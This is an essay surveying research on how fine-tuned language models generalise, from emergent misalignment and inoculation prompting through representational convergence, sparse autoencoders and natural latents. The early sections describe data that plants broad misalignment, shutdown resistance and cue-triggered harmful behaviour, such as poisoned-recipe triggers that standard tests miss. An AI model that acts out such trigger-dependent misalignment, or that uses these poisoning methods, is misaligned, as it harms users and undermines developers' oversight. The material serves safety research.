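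Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how closely the narrow and broad behaviour are tied together. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one area, under many training settings, and measured the rate of unsafe answers there (p_in) and in another area (p_out). The rates fell roughly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how much of a change in one area carries over to the other. Suppose the unsafe rate on medical questions rises from 50% to 84%, and the rate on do-it-yourself questions starts at 10%. The second rate then rises to about 26% if the slope is 0.63, or about 18% if it is 0.37.

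For each pair of areas, one line fitted all five models fairly well, though for unsafe advice, predictions for a model left out of the fit were only moderately good. Stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and low-rank updates, which have fewer adjustable numbers, hardly changed the slope. They mostly made the model learn less of everything. The choice of layers mattered more for medical and do-it-yourself advice, where the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. This may be because changing later layers can do less to alter how the model represents the whole situation, but the experiment doesn't test this. For sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, the choice of layers made little difference, since the behaviour spread almost completely either way.

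Models mostly learn the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code, before further training on the same examples makes them broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40, when the model had already acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. The average over all the runs with misalignment was also 93%. Stopping early is therefore a remedy that usually sacrifices little of the skill, although it gave up 13% and 25% in two of the seven runs. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment grew as the training loss fell, which is compatible with this result because the loss can keep falling after a model has mostly learned the task.

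### Old names for birds

In December 2025, Betley and co-workers reported several cases of what they call weird generalisation. In one of them, they fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. The model then began to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century, according to Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. At least two rules fit such data:

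| Question | "Use old names for birds" | "Answer as in the nineteenth century" |
|---|---|---|
| What is this bird called? | an old name | an old name |
| What year is it? | the present year | a year in the 1800s |
| What is the fastest way to send a message abroad? | the internet | the telegraph |

This is close to Goodman's riddle, because the two rules differ over a date. All the examples are about birds, and they fit both a modern speaker with antique vocabulary and one living in the 1800s. No number of further bird names would distinguish the two.

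Goodman's own solution even seems to favour the model's choice. He preferred "entrenched" predicates, those that people had often used in past predictions. In human writing, outdated bird names presumably appear mostly in old books, alongside old opinions and old technology, and very rarely in text that is otherwise modern. If entrenchment depends on the written record, "nineteenth-century speaker" is the entrenched category, and the narrow rule of changing only the bird names looks more like grue. A learner that followed past usage would then produce the wrong result for developers who wanted only the old bird names.

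A related dataset pairs numbers with place names, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for the Polish city of Gdańsk. It contains no nationalist text, but here too the names are much more typical of one kind of speaker than of others. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports a replication on Qwen3-14B, in which the fine-tuned model expressed German nationalism and brought up the imperial and Nazi eras without being asked about them.

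Such effects are hard to foresee by reading the data. Ye and colleagues automated the search for datasets that look ordinary but have a surprising side effect, and collected 6,575 of them for eight target behaviours, including resistance to being shut down. They then showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The model may have done better because it shares some of the associations that cause the side effects. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic reported that data meant to teach business skills had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The company discovered this after releasing the model.

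### Blocking a concept during training

If a model generalises through an unwanted concept, developers can try to make that concept unavailable while it learns. Casademunt and co-workers proposed this in 2025 under the name concept ablation fine-tuning. First, someone has to find a direction v in the model's activations that represents the concept. During fine-tuning, the activations h at that layer are then replaced by

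h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. The subtraction removes whatever part of h lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Training can't lower the loss by making the model more villainous along that direction, so it has to fit the examples in some other way.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and gave a better trade-off between alignment and task performance than early stopping. It also takes much more work, because developers have to train a sparse autoencoder for each model and people have to interpret its features. Nobody has shown that the method works over the range of model sizes that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

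The effect depends heavily on the choice of concept. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a similar method for a model that predicts from medical notes whether a patient will die. Blocking features that reflected artefacts in the notes improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. A person can tell the two groups apart by reading the text that activates them. The method helps less when the harmful generalisation depends on a feature that looks innocent or that nobody can interpret.

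### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two groups proposed a simpler remedy in October 2025, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers keep the bad answers in the training data but add an instruction to give them. They then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues first demonstrated this with harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Normally the model carries both habits over to other questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals had the opposite effect. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the difference in which habit generalized came from the added sentence.

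They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and unpopular tastes. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In GPT-4.1-mini, the misalignment rate fell from about 20% to about 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein. A similar prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues attribute the result to "explaining away". If the prompt already describes the assistant as evil, evil answers are unsurprising, and training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. This would also explain the educational control, where the user's request accounts for the flaws.

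Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against a more familiar shortcut. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data in which reviews had high scores if they mentioned ambiance and low scores otherwise. The test data reversed this relation. Instructing the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading relation. The method also reduced cheating on programming tests, sycophancy and toxic replies.

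The exact wording can matter. In the sycophancy experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that best brings out the bad behaviour before training, since such prompts usually inoculate best. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted behaviour in the emergent misalignment experiments, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests. Developers also still have to know which behaviour to name, since a vague instruction about the reviews worked less well than one that mentioned ambiance.

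### Misalignment that returns with a cue

More seriously, an inoculated model may have learned a conditional rule. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on the standard questions but badly when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. Harmless instructions of a similar form, and even instructions with the opposite meaning, could set off the bad behaviour. Training on the model's own answers or including written reasoning in the data reduced the effect but did not remove it.

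Mixing in good examples can also leave misalignment that standard questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations didn't remove the problem either.

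Another experiment used training recipes in which the assistant added a poisonous ingredient only when the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The examples supported a narrow rule about fish recipes, but the model had extended it to other kinds of harm in conversations about the sea. This resembles the classifier that reverses its answers when a pixel is yellow, and ordinary tests miss both behaviors because they don't include the trigger.

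*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) partly explains this by proposing that a learned behaviour spreads more widely when the training context is closer to the model's default character. In one experiment, a model learned to cheat on tasks while playing a "Competitor", and the cheating was largely confined to that role, scoring 34.6 points on a measure of narrowness. When the researchers first trained the role to respond more like the default assistant, the score fell to 2.0. An inoculation prompt that calls the assistant evil presumably works by moving the training context away from the default, so the behaviour stays tied to contexts the model treats as equivalent to the training one.

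That context can be wider than the developers intended. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a variant that ties the bad behaviour to an invented word for a kind of quarantine. Without any cue, 17% of answers outside the training area were misaligned. Mentioning a quarantine raised this to 37%, and mentioning a simulation to 33%. Prompts that denied being in quarantine often had a similar effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts best revive a suppressed behaviour when they put the model into internal states close to those of the inoculated training. Similarity of wording or meaning predicts revival less well. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests that testers who look for triggers by reading prompts will miss some that the model treats as alike.

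## How closely learned representations match human concepts

Quine argued that every learner needs some standard of similarity before it can generalise. A language model's standard can differ from ours, since prompts that look harmless to people can produce internal states in a fine-tuned model that resemble those from its training. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how closely one learner's standard matches another's, or ours. If very different learners kept arriving at the same categories, a new system would probably arrive at them too.

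### Comparing two representations

We can compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one places close together and which it places far apart. We can't compare their activations one by one, because one network may represent a photo with 768 activations and the other with 4,096, and the fifth activation in one has no counterpart in the other.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a simple version of this idea. They run the same n inputs through models A and B, find the k nearest neighbours of each input in each model, and count how many neighbours the two lists share:

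score = average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a cat photo are another cat, a fox and a dog in model A, and the same other cat, the same dog and a sofa in model B. Two of the three match, so this photo contributes 2/3 to the similarity score. The method can also compare an image model with a language model if every image has a caption. The image model gets the images, the language model gets the captions, and each image counts as the same item as its caption.

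Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is more demanding because it uses the size of every similarity. If f(x) is a model's list of activations for input x, the similarities K_ij = f(x_i) · f(x_j) form a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. After subtracting the averages of the rows and columns, we measure how well the two models' tables line up:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the tables. CKA is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the two measures can disagree about the same pair of models. If we stretch the distances in a model unevenly without changing their order, every input keeps its neighbours, but CKA can fall.

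### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

Their evidence includes a comparison of 78 vision models. The models that did well on a broad collection of visual tasks had similar neighbours to each other, while the weak models varied more. They also compared vision models with language models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with the vision models, though neither kind had learned from the other's data. (Some of the vision models, such as CLIP, had learned from captions, and these agreed more closely still.)

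Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Consider a learner that has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions its best representation satisfies

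f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

so things are similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, and a learner that has only pictures ends up with the same similarities as a learner that has only text.

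Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photos, and got roughly the same arrangement as in human colour perception. Representations from language models also gave roughly this arrangement. This gives some reason to hope that an AI system will treat "green" as a natural concept.

But most captions leave out much of the picture. Huh and colleagues note that words hardly convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their image–text score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

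*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates four claims that the original hypothesis combines: that models share some structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. Neighbour scores directly test only the first two claims, and they don't test whether people share the same structure.

### Which part of the agreement is real

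A score of 0.16 is well above chance. The expected neighbour score for two unrelated representations is k/(n−1) for k neighbours and n images, or about 0.01 with the usual 10 neighbours and 1,024 images. CKA is harder to interpret because its chance level rises with the number of activations per input, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows. Wide networks therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Deep networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, compared with 100 pairs for two models with 10 layers each.

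Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair the images with the wrong captions many times, repeat the whole search for the best layers each time, and find the threshold τ that such meaningless pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but they find little evidence of convergence on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) accepts the difference between neighbours and distances but notes that neighbour scores and CKA differ in what they compare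 as well as in how far they look.

Shi and colleagues argue that this correction can remove a real trend, because the threshold for a best match depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not change whether CKA rose or fell with model size. They consider it an open question whether models converge on distances.

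A further objection concerns the number of images. With only 1,024 to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a much larger collection, an image model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million images with captions:

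| Size of collection | Agreement on 10 nearest neighbours | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it was always the nearest 1%, agreement stayed about the same. This suggests that image models and language models form similar broad groups, such as vehicles, but mostly differ in which items they place closest together within a group. Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in agreement comes at least partly from using a fixed number of neighbours, which covers shorter distances as the collection grows. That is true, but it can't explain the whole fall, because pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

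Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better descriptions would close the gap, using captions of up to 500 words written for ImageNet photos. Agreement between image and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, which is dominated by the broadest differences, but only 51–58% when measured by comparing the full ranking of distances. The language models arranged the fine distinctions differently from the vision models but agreed closely with one another about them, so the distinctions were not noise.

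Agreement between language and vision models may not keep rising with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones did not continue the trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the captions make a large difference. Across 21 language models, the correlation between knowledge-test scores and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human-written ones. Cutting the careful captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. Accuracy on mathematical problems didn't correlate significantly with agreement. With good captions, the neighbour score itself rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind of data.

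Some of the agreement also doesn't come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random parameters. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, and that much of their similarity comes from their shared architecture. The random models can hardly have converged on a model of reality, so a high CKA is weak evidence of such convergence. The comparison is less decisive about the effect of training, because the CKA expected by chance could differ between trained and random models.

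I think this evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Models trained on photos and models trained on text learn many of the same broad categories, and models trained on the same kind of data agree in much more detail. But people took the photos and wrote the text, and they mostly recorded human-scale things that interest people. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often design systems to resemble human reasoning. The models' agreement could come from the data, the design or both, so we can't tell from it what a system trained on very different data would learn.

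### Translating without a dictionary

An embedding model turns a text into a single list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such models give the same text quite different lists. But if they arrange texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to match the arrangements without being told which lists come from the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

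Jha and colleagues took a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, computed from different texts, and trained a translator between them. The translator converts each embedding into a shared intermediate form and then into the format of the other model. Its training combines several requirements:

- Another network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so.
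- Translating an embedding to the other model and back should return the original.
- Texts that were close together before translation should still be close afterwards.

To test the translator, the researchers gave it an embedding of a new text and checked whether the result was closer to the other model's embedding of that text than to any other embedding in the test batch. The table covers only pairs of models built on different underlying networks, because some models built on the same network had compatible embeddings from the start.

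| New texts | Texts to choose from | Correct match |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training texts | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Similar to the training texts, but one model is CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The result for familiar texts is the best evidence so far that language models share detailed structure. The researchers gave the translator no pairs of embeddings known to have the same meaning, so it could only have used the arrangement of the points. But the method needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, reducing the number of embeddings from one model from 50,000 to 10,000 lowered the share of correct matches from 81% to 1%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

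A translation between two models' embeddings can be roughly right but too imprecise to tell cases apart. For one pair of models, the average cosine similarity between the translated and true embeddings was 0.83 on familiar texts and 0.82 on medical records. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) But the share of correct matches fell from 84% on familiar texts to 1% on medical records. The translations apparently landed in the region for medical records but rarely near the right record. Someone who checked only the average similarity would have thought the translator worked equally well on both.

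Jha and colleagues could still recover some information from the medical records, including diseases that never appeared in the translator's training texts. But both models in each pair had learned from human writing. A successful translation between them shows that we could read one model's embeddings if we could already read the other's, but it doesn't test whether either model's concepts match people's.

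### Which one is the odd one out?

Psychologists can compare similarity judgments from a person and a model by using sets of three pictures and finding which one each picks as the odd one out. A person who sees a dog, a fish and a chair will probably choose the chair. For a model, researchers compute the similarity of each pair of pictures, take the most similar pair, and count the remaining picture as its choice. Random guessing would match the person's choice 33% of the time.

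Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected human choices for three sorts of question. Some sets of pictures came from broadly different categories, some came from within one category, and some tested the boundary between two categories. They compared the choices of several vision models with the majority choice of the people, before and after retraining the models on human-like judgements:

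| Pictures | Original models | Retrained models | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| From within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A model can score higher than people because it only has to match the majority, and an individual person often disagrees with the majority. On two of the three kinds of question, people agree with each other less than two-thirds of the time. So even for ordinary objects, there isn't one exact human standard for a model to match.

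The original models distinguished categories very well, which many of them had learned to do from labelled photos. They were much worse at representing how broad categories relate to each other. One of them placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. Labels such as "lizard" and "fig" don't indicate which categories are alike, so a network can get every label right whether it places lizards closer to figs or to fish.

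The retraining supplied this missing information. Collecting millions of human judgements would have been very expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large vision model to predict a smaller set of existing judgements. This "teacher" matched people's choices in 61.7% of new cases, where the maximum possible given the inconsistency of human judgements was about 66.7%. They used the teacher to group ordinary photos and to assign probabilities to the three possible answers for many new sets of pictures. They then fine-tuned other vision models to give similar probabilities.

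After retraining, lizards moved closer to other animals in the models' representations. For the broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Retraining also improved results in 32 of 40 comparisons where the models had to learn new categories from a single labelled photo of each. On natural photos that networks tend to misclassify but people don't, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

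These results also bear on the claim that good models converge by themselves. Before the retraining, vision models with different training objectives arranged the pictures quite differently overall. Afterwards their arrangements were much more alike, because the models had learned from the same teacher, which had learned from people. The photos alone hadn't led them to the human arrangement of broad categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then state-of-the-art models trained on both text and images, did about as well as the better original vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones, so adding text to the training wasn't enough either.

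Designers could use the same method for concepts they care about, but it needs people who can judge those concepts reliably. Most adults can say whether a lizard is more like a fish or a fig, but they may be less able to judge which of three unfamiliar plans differs most in safety from the other two.

### Looking for the units inside a model

Similarity scores compare whole arrangements and don't identify individual concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the variables in a network's computation to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit both and then look for evidence. They also name an unproved conjecture on which this kind of research depends, that people can understand the methods a network learns when it generalises well.

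The most common tool for finding such variables is the sparse autoencoder, which OpenAI researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

1. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and record its activations h at one layer.
2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, a = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations as ĥ = W_d a + b_d. Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one feature.
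4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a_i. The term with λ penalises feature strengths, so most of them end up at zero for any given text.
5. People or another model read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name.

The procedure also has an inductive bias, so the resulting list may not match the model's own concepts. Suppose a network represents ten colours and ten shapes as separate directions of length 1, all at right angles. For a red circle, h is the sum of the "red" and "circle" directions. A sparse autoencoder with 20 features can reconstruct every h perfectly by learning one feature for each colour and each shape. One with 100 features can do the same by learning one for each combination, such as "red circle".

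| Features learned | Number needed | Active for a red circle | Penalty (Σ a_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 20 | "red" and "circle", each with strength 1 | 2 |
| Combinations | 100 | "red circle", with strength √2 | 1.41 |

The penalty is lower for combinations of colour and shape, so training pushes the larger autoencoder to learn them even though the network represents colour and shape separately. By choosing the number of features, researchers partly decide which units they will find.

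The random starting point of training can also affect which features the autoencoder learns. With 60 features, it could learn the 20 separate colours and shapes along with 40 of the 100 combinations. If all the combinations are equally common, any 40 give the same loss, so two runs on the same activations could produce different lists, with no basis in the data for preferring one.

Interventions don't completely solve this problem. Adding the "red circle" direction to the activations makes the network behave as if it had received a red circle, because the direction contains both "red" and "circle". This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but the result would be the same if the network treated red circles as a single unit. Similarly, the experiments on GPT-4o show that the "toxic persona" direction causes bad behaviour, but not that the model has one concept of a villain. Researchers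 can at least train several autoencoders of different sizes, from different starting points, and give more weight to features that keep appearing.

### Green, grue and the inputs nobody tested

Each of these comparisons uses a particular set of inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two representations may have the same structure on one distribution of inputs and differ on another, so a claim of convergence has to specify the distribution. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that agreement depends on the data as well as the models.

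Goodman's stones show how complete the agreement can be. Suppose two models each describe a stone with two numbers. The first number is 3 for green stones and 0 for blue ones in one model, and 3 for grue stones and 0 for bleen ones in the other. The second number is the stone's size in centimetres in both models.

| Stone | "Green" model | "Grue" model |
|---|---|---|
| Green, 1 cm, examined before t | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
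| Green, 2 cm, examined before t | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Blue, 1 cm, examined before t | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue, 2 cm, examined before t | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Green, 1 cm, first examined after t | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue, 1 cm, first examined after t | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |

On the first four stones, every distance is the same in both models, so the neighbour score and CKA are both 1, and the models always choose the same odd one out. Correcting for chance would not change these results, and neither would using 15 million stones examined before t. A translator trained on these stones would learn to copy the numbers unchanged. After t, it would translate the "grue" model's description of a green stone, (0, 1), into the "green" model's description of a blue one.

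Testing the models only on new stones doesn't reveal the difference either. The "grue" model swaps the two colours, but green stones are still close to each other and 3 units away from blue ones of the same size. The distances between new stones are therefore the same in both models, and so is any score that depends only on those distances.

The models disagree only when the test combines old and new stones. Take an old green stone, an old blue stone and a new green stone, all 1 cm across. The "green" model makes the old blue stone the odd one out, while the "grue" model makes it the old green one. Even in a combined test, an average can hide their disagreement. In a large collection with equal numbers of green and blue stones, of which 1% are new, the models would still agree on the single nearest neighbour about 97% of the time.

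*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the debate about convergence with what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network enters the same internal state when shown a cat and when shown a fox at dusk, that state could represent "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "cat or fox at dusk" and always be right. The paper argues that similarity scores can't settle such questions without a further criterion for what a state represents, and suggests looking at how the network uses the state in its tasks. For the two models of stones, this would mean testing what each does with a green stone after t. Retraining them on human judgements would also work, but only if some of the judgements compared old stones with new ones.

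## When one model's concepts can be translated into another's

A proof can cover every case that satisfies its assumptions, whereas similarity scores cover only the inputs tested. Much of the mathematical work on translating concepts grew out of John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay arguing against it, describes the hypothesis as the claim that some fairly small summaries of the world capture what matters for prediction, and that we should expect a wide variety of cognitive systems to converge on them. Wentworth also expects people to use these summaries in everyday thought. Even humans don't converge completely, since *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people share abstractions like "cat" and "pain" but disagree about whether some colours are blue or green.

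Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and Wentworth treats it as mostly an empirical claim. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a narrower result in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different internal variables, and ask when one agent can be sure that its variables translate into the other's.

### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, both predict two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and they agree on the probability of every combination of values. Each also has a latent variable Λ that explains why the two parts are related. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions on such a variable.

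*Mediation* means that the parts are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that we can work out Λ from either part alone, using some functions f₁ and f₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk tell us nothing more about the other. Other descriptions of the same gas fail one of the conditions:

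| Latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | yes | yes |
| Position and speed of every molecule in the first chunk | yes | no, the second chunk doesn't reveal them |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 °C | no, each chunk still says more about the other | yes |

The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

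To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know the value of Bob's variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But Alice's variable is redundant, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both always equal it. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Alice's variable therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of his.

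For the other direction, Alice's guarantee must hold for every variable that Bob might use. He could use X₁, which always satisfies mediation because once we know X₁, we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too. Her variable therefore satisfies redundancy, and since we already assumed mediation, it is a natural latent.

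If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the argument works in both directions, so each variable is a function of the other. Otherwise, the argument guarantees only that Bob has the information needed to calculate the other variable. For example, if he keeps track of every molecule in the first chunk, he has enough information to calculate the temperature but may have no concept of it.

The calculation may also be infeasible in practice. In their 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme, Erik and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled data contains all the original information, so the original is translatable according to a theorem about information, even though nobody can carry out the translation.

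### Two batches of coin flips

Real variables rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε. These two quantities are the average uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

An example is a coin of unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same one. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By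 the theorem, the bias determines the median to within twice this amount, about 0.12 bits.

A rough check gives the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only for coins within 0.03 of fair. About 6% of coins are that close to fair, and for each the uncertainty is at most one bit.

The median fails mediation, so it is not itself a natural latent. Even if we know that both batches came up mostly heads, 900 heads in the first still suggests about 900 in the second. The bias comes closer, since either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it. The proven error bound grows with the number of parts, so for 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts instead of making each roll its own part.

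### Testing the theorem on grue

Now let X₁ be the colour of an emerald first examined before a date T, and X₂ the colour of one first examined after T. Suppose there are two worlds, one where the two stones always share a colour and one where their colours always differ.

| First stone, second stone | Probability if they always share a colour | Probability if they always differ |
|---|---|---|
| green, green | 1/2 | 0 |
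| green, blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| blue, green | 0 | 1/2 |
| blue, blue | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Natural latent** | **colour (both green or both blue)** | **grueness (both grue or both bleen)** |

If the two stones always share a colour, you can tell that colour from either one, and they are otherwise unrelated, so shared colour is a natural latent. If they always differ in colour, a green first stone comes with a blue second one, and both are grue by Goodman's definition. You can then tell from either stone whether the pair is grue or bleen, so shared grueness is a natural latent for the same reason.

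The theorem alone doesn't make green the more natural concept. If we swap the words "green" and "blue" for the second stone only, one world turns into the other, and neither mediation nor redundancy depends on what we call the values of a part. This is Goodman's point about the two dictionaries. But the joint distribution across T, meaning the probabilities of the combinations, does determine which concept is natural. The riddle puts that distribution in doubt, because nobody has seen a complete pair before T. Knowing the probabilities for each stone separately wouldn't help, since each is green half the time in both worlds.

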